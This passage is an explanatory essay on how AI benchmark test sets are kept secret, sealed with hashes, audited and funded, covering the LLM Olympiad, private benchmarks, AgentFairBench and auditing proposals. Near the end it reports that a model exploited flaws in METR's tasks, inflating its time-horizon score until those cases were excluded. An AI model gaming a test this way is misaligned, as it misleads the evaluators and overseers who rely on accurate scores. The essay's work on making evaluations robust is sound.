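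An enclave might also help guard against substituted models. It could sign a fingerprint of the weights it tested, and the developer could later use the same kind of proof to show that its public service runs those weights. But the developer would then have to run the service in enclaves too, which is much more demanding than running a single test in one.

But all this protects the questions and the model only during the run. Somebody still has to write good questions beforehand, because the enclave will run a bad test too. The questions also have to be kept secret before the run. AVERI's staff and the prompt writers have seen material that Google has not, and a developer could still try to get it from them.

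Grading is harder to check when the developer can't see the test. OpenAI helped uncover the errors in FrontierMath because it could see the questions and most of the answers. Google could see neither AVERI's prompts nor its own model's responses, so it couldn't have noticed a faulty prompt or an unfair grade. A custodian that uses an enclave should pay a second outside group to regrade a sample, and could also show the developer a few disputed items and then retire them.

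MLCommons now has to decide what to do with the pilot's prompts, which came from a reserve that no model had processed before. If the enclave worked, Google learned nothing about their wording, and MLCommons can use them again on another company's model. If MLCommons doubts the code that AVERI couldn't inspect, it should treat the prompts as semi-private and keep the rest of the reserve for later. The attestation can confirm which software was running but not what the uninspected part did, so it can't establish whether the prompts stayed secret.

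## Proposals for sealing a test set and releasing it afterwards

MLCommons can reuse its prompts only while it believes that no outsider has read them. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes a test that avoids this problem, because its organisers would use each set of tasks once and publish it a few weeks later. The idea comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which keeps its problems secret until the contest.

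### An exam with a timetable

The organisers first publish the rules, which cover the format of questions and answers, the limits on time and length, the scoring, and what the organisers will release afterwards. The organisers keep even the types of task secret, so a developer can't prepare its model for a particular subject. The table gives the schedule that Cruz and Aji suggest for a first round, with a running total.

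| Step | Time allowed | Finished by week |
|---|---|---|
| Collect tasks through an open call | 4–6 weeks | 4–6 |
| Choose and seal the tasks | 4 weeks | 8–10 |
| Invite developers to enter models | 4–6 weeks | 12–16 |
| Freeze the entries | A fixed deadline | 12–16 |
| Run every entry | 1–2 weeks | 13–18 |
| Announce the results | At a workshop | 13–18 or later |
| Publish the tasks and code | 2–4 weeks | 15–22 or later |

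People who write tasks can't enter models in the same round. A small committee chooses among the proposed tasks and checks them for ambiguous wording and scoring loopholes. Separate groups set the rules, run the models and write the report, so nobody controls the whole process. The first round would have 5 to 10 tasks, each with 100 to 500 questions, and every model would be tested with the same harness.

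Each developer has to commit to one version before it sees a task, which removes the best-of-27 problem without the Ladder's restrictions on feedback.

The organisers run open-weight models themselves and record a hash of each one, so readers can check later which version produced a score. For a closed model, they send the questions to the developer's server, and the developer promises not to update the model during the test. The server can keep a copy of the questions, as in any test through an API. The best argument for using a test set only once is that this copy is of little use after the test, because the organisers publish the questions soon afterwards anyway.

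In Cruz and Aji's timetable, a task submitted on the first day exists for 12 to 16 weeks before the models are frozen, and its author or the committee could leak it in that time. This weakens their claim that developers can't tune models on problems that don't yet exist in any accessible form. An exam could copy the hernia trial's telephone service by freezing the models before the tasks are written, but the models would then be months old when the results came out.

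### What a published hash proves

Until the tasks are public, outsiders have to trust that nobody edits them. For example, if the answer to a question is 7 and a favoured model outputs 8, someone on the committee could quietly change the answer key. To rule this out, the custodian can publish a hash of the sealed file before the test, the same kind of fingerprint that an enclave uses for its software.

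SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns any file into a string of 64 characters, even an answer key that contains only a single digit.

| Contents of the file | First 16 characters of its hash |
|---|---|
| 7 | 7902699be42c8a8e |
| 8 | 2c624232cdd22177 |

The custodian publishes the file's hash before the freeze. After the results, it releases the file, and anyone can compute the hash and compare. If even one character has changed, the hashes won't match. To hide a change, the custodian would have had to prepare two different files with the same hash in advance. Finding such a pair for SHA-256 would take about $2^{128}$ attempts, which no computer can manage.

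The example also shows that hashing a short answer directly can reveal it, since a developer could hash all ten digits and see which one matches. A key to 20 multiple-choice questions with four options has about a trillion possible versions, and a modern graphics processor can try them all in minutes. Cruz and Aji avoid this by hashing an encrypted archive, which nobody can guess without the encryption key. The custodian should also publish a hash of that key, because some encryption methods let a cheat build one archive that decrypts to two different texts with two different keys.

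A matching hash doesn't show that 7 was the right answer, that nobody leaked the file before the test, or that the custodian graded the models with that file. Outsiders can check the last of these for open-weight models by running them again. A dishonest custodian could also publish hashes of several versions in different places and later mention only the convenient one, so the rules should specify in advance where the one valid hash will appear.

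Sometimes the answer key will be wrong, and the custodian will have a good reason to change the file. Cruz and Aji propose that the custodian disclose the mistake, correct it and rerun every entry. If the custodian also publishes the original file, readers can check it against the hash and judge whether the correction was fair.

### What could still go wrong

Cruz and Aji assume that developers will exploit any ambiguity in the rules and that organisers will make mistakes, and they don't expect the procedure to prevent all of this. A new task may resemble something already on the web, for example, so they would describe a good result as stronger evidence of general ability than an ordinary leaderboard result, but not as proof that the model had never seen the questions.

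Cruz and Aji worry more about closed models, because a developer's server could pass the questions to another model or use forbidden tools. The organisers would ask a few questions twice and look for inconsistent answers, which might reveal that the model had changed during the test. This wouldn't catch a developer that used a stronger model throughout, and an unchanged model can also give two different answers. Cruz and Aji would therefore rank closed models separately and label those results as less certain. That label is honest, but most leading models are closed, so most people would want to read the less certain ranking.

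The small number of tasks is a problem for every model. Suppose one model's lead over another has a standard deviation of 15 points across tasks. With eight tasks, the average lead has a standard error of about 5 points, and adding more questions to each task won't reduce it below that. Cruz and Aji suggest choosing tasks from different areas and reporting a score for each one, which at least lets readers see whether a model won because of one or two favourable tasks.

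Nobody had tried the plan when it was published. It also relies on people writing good tasks for an unproven event and keeping them secret for months, in return for public credit and perhaps an award. Writing a typical FrontierMath problem would be a lot to ask on those terms.

### Private questions, public design

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, would keep the questions secret for longer and publish the benchmark's design instead. The design is a statement of what the benchmark is meant to measure, with evidence that it does so. They would keep the benchmark's content private, which consists of the questions, the answer key, the rule for marking answers and the method of combining the marks into a score.

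The oldest example Truong and colleagues give is the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The College Board, which runs it, keeps current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Someone who sits the exam can remember only a few questions, whereas testing a model through its developer's API gives the developer the full text of every question. Truong and colleagues therefore want stricter secrecy for AI tests than for the SAT, with hidden questions that change regularly.

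They are inconsistent about scoring. They define private content to include the marking rule and the method of combining marks, but they also argue that benchmark builders should disclose the scoring criteria. Hiding the weights can encourage developers to work on everything tested. In one economic model they review, the tester announces two possible sets of weights and chooses between them at random. On an AI test, coding might count for 70% and biology for 30%, or the reverse, so a developer that dislikes risk will work on both subjects. In other models they review, secrecy backfires, for instance when the tester doesn't know what developers believe about the test.

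Secret weights also let a custodian decide, after seeing the scores, which skill should count most. The custodian could rule this out, and still keep developers from knowing the weights in advance, by publishing a hash of the weights before the test and revealing the weights with the results.

### Auditing questions that stay secret

*AgentFairBench* goes further in letting outsiders check a private set. It tests whether AI agents make different decisions about job applicants, borrowers and patients when only the person's name changes. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) publish one part of the benchmark and keep another private. For the private part, they publish a manifest with the number of items, the mix of subjects and difficulty levels, the rules for writing items, a shortened hash of each item and a hash of the whole file.

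Morla and colleagues write that a third party can use the manifest to confirm, without seeing any items, that the private set existed before anyone was scored, has the stated composition and hasn't changed since. This claim is too strong, because a hash doesn't show whether an item is an easy question about lending, a hard one about medicine or a page of nonsense. Until somebody opens the items, the manifest only records what the team promised and when.

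According to the paper, the manifest can't show whether the items are any good, so one practitioner in each field rated every profile. The practitioners agreed with 40 of the 48 difficulty labels. The private set hasn't yet been used for its main purpose, since all the results in the paper are self-reported.

Each private item also includes a canary, an unusual string of characters that a model should output only if the string was in its training data. But Morla and colleagues print the string in their public repository. A model that repeats it may have been trained on the repository and not on the private items, so repetition alone is weak evidence of a leak.

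### Whether outsiders can find errors and slant

The main objection to all secret tests is that outsiders can't check them. Cruz and Aji illustrate the value of such checks with GSM8k, an arithmetic test. Its questions were public, so anyone could have corrected them, and researchers produced a corrected version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected version.

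The Olympiad answers the objection best, because everyone gets the questions, answers and code two to four weeks after the ranking. By then, however, developers may already have advertised their scores. The organisers could call the ranking provisional until outsiders have had a month or two to look for mistakes.

Publishing a test's design mainly helps people notice slant in what it covers. Readers of the specification can see whether a test of "general intelligence" consists mostly of programming, but not whether the answer to a particular question is wrong. FrontierMath's aims were well known, and Epoch still had to correct or remove about two-fifths of the problems. The method of Morla and colleagues prevents quiet changes to the items, but it doesn't detect errors, because a faulty item can still have a valid hash.

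If each item is hashed separately, the custodian can reveal a sample for checking and keep the rest sealed. After the custodian publishes the hashes, an outsider picks items at random, and the custodian opens only those. Anyone can then check the opened items against the hashes to confirm that the custodian hasn't substituted better ones. If 50 of 1,000 items are faulty, a random sample of 60 will include at least one of them about 96% of the time. The sample also gives a fair estimate of how many of the remaining items are faulty, though the custodian loses the 6% of its questions that it opened. This works much less well for a small set such as FrontierMath's Tier 4, which has fewer than 60 problems.

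### Who would appoint and pay the custodian

These proposals leave open who should employ the custodian. Truong and colleagues warn that if a company builds private tests and also sells services to developers, it may shape the tests to suit those clients. Their example is Scale AI, which sells training data to developers and also ranks their models.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal, which covers a company's security and management as well as its models. Brundage works at AVERI, the nonprofit that encrypted the prompts in Google's enclave pilot, and several co-authors work for other groups that test AI models, so they stand to gain from more audits.

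Brundage and colleagues deal with custody only in part. They say developers should promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's questions, or on the model's answers, without the auditor's consent. They also say auditors should consider adding canaries. But they seem to assume that each auditor will look after its own questions, and they don't discuss whether someone else should.

Brundage and colleagues are more worried about who pays auditors. AI companies and philanthropists now pay for most outside assessment. Under AEF-1, a new standard for evaluators, payment shouldn't depend on the findings. Brundage and colleagues think this isn't enough, since an auditor may still want the company to hire it again or give it access to the next model. They discuss payment by insurers, large customers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy. They find insurers promising because an insurer loses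 money if it misjudges a risk. But there is little evidence on how well any of these options would work, so they recommend none and ask for progress by the end of 2026.

Auditors can't easily spread their income across many clients in such a small industry. Independence rules in other fields often treat 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees as too much to receive from one client. An auditor whose only clients were six AI companies paying equal fees would get about 17% from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit may have to be higher for AI. They also want an official body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies, that can inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation.

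The full audit report would go to the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. Arbitrators would settle disputes over what to leave out. This is better than letting the company write its own account, but the company would still largely control publication.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practice among the forum's member AI companies. These developers decide when to bring in outside assessors and how deeply to involve them, based on what they think is useful. Assessors may use their own methods but must protect the developer's confidential information. The forum says nothing about the developer protecting the assessor's questions, and it leaves funding and the rules for sharing findings to future work.

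OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is mostly about running a test well. It recommends private or newly written tasks where possible and treats broken questions as a standard risk. It also gives an example of why scores need checking. METR, an independent evaluation group, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR excluded the cases where the model had exploited a flaw in the test. OpenAI wants reports to describe the tasks and these checks, as far as security and confidentiality allow. The playbook doesn't discuss who should hold the questions, pay the evaluator or decide what to publish.

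The White House accord of September 2026 may have a more immediate effect. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. In December they agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

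| Proposal | Does it cover custody of test sets? | Who pays? | Who may publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Partly, through limits on what developers may do with the questions | Mostly companies and philanthropists now; no replacement chosen | The company, with a summary the auditor calls fair |
| Frontier Model Forum | No | Left for later | Left for later |
| OpenAI | No, beyond a preference for private or new tasks | Not discussed | Not discussed |
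| White House accord, as reported | Not mentioned | Presumably the company that hires the auditor | Not mentioned |

Drug sponsors generally choose and pay their own monitoring committees, so a company that pays its own auditor would not be unusual in medicine. But the FDA can refuse to rely on a trial it doesn't trust, as it did with the LIGHT trial. Under a voluntary accord, nobody has the same power over an AI company whose auditor is too friendly.

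### When to use, disclose and publish

The proposals imply different timetables. Cruz and Aji would use a set only after the freeze and give each model one attempt, perhaps in one event a year. That protects the questions, but a model released just after the freeze might not be scored for almost a year. Brundage and colleagues want a review whenever something important happens, such as a release or a serious incident, because an audit can be out of date within days. They would review things that change more slowly, such as how a company is run, once or twice a year.

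Testing every release uses up questions quickly if each test exposes them. Suppose a custodian has 2,000 unused questions and takes a fresh batch for each closed model. Batches of 100 would last for 20 tests, but a score near 50% would have a standard error of 5 points. Batches of 400 would halve the error but last for only five tests. The batches also have to be equally hard. Truong and colleagues want hidden questions replaced regularly, so someone has to keep paying people to write new ones.

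A custodian may need to report a dangerous result before the scheduled announcement. It would have to write most of the rule for doing so itself, because Cruz and Aji discuss dangerous tasks rather than dangerous scores, and the reporting plan of Brundage and colleagues is for finished audits. It could decide beforehand which results would count as dangerous, such as a model completing a whole cyberattack without help. After such a result, a second expert would check that the model hadn't exploited a flaw in the test, since METR's correction shows how much that can matter. The custodian would then tell the developer and an authority that can act, without needing to reveal the questions.

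The contract has to allow the evaluator, before the test begins, to raise an alarm without the developer's permission. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access to future models, so an evaluator that has to ask permission has a reason to keep quiet.

For most tasks, Cruz and Aji would publish everything within two to four weeks of the results. If a task could help attackers, the organisers could release it later or with parts removed. Brundage and colleagues add that some biosecurity questions and answers shouldn't circulate widely. A second group of experts would have to check those in private. Neither Truong and colleagues nor Morla and colleagues set a date for opening a private set, so mistakes in it could stay hidden for as long as people use it.

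Publishing a set also makes it unsuitable for comparing this year's models with next year's, which may have trained on it. Cruz and Aji would keep a small bank of unreleased problems for later rounds, but they don't want to use any problem twice. A custodian that wants to measure progress from year to year has to repeat at least a few questions. It should keep those out of the annual release and, where it can, run them only on models it hosts itself.
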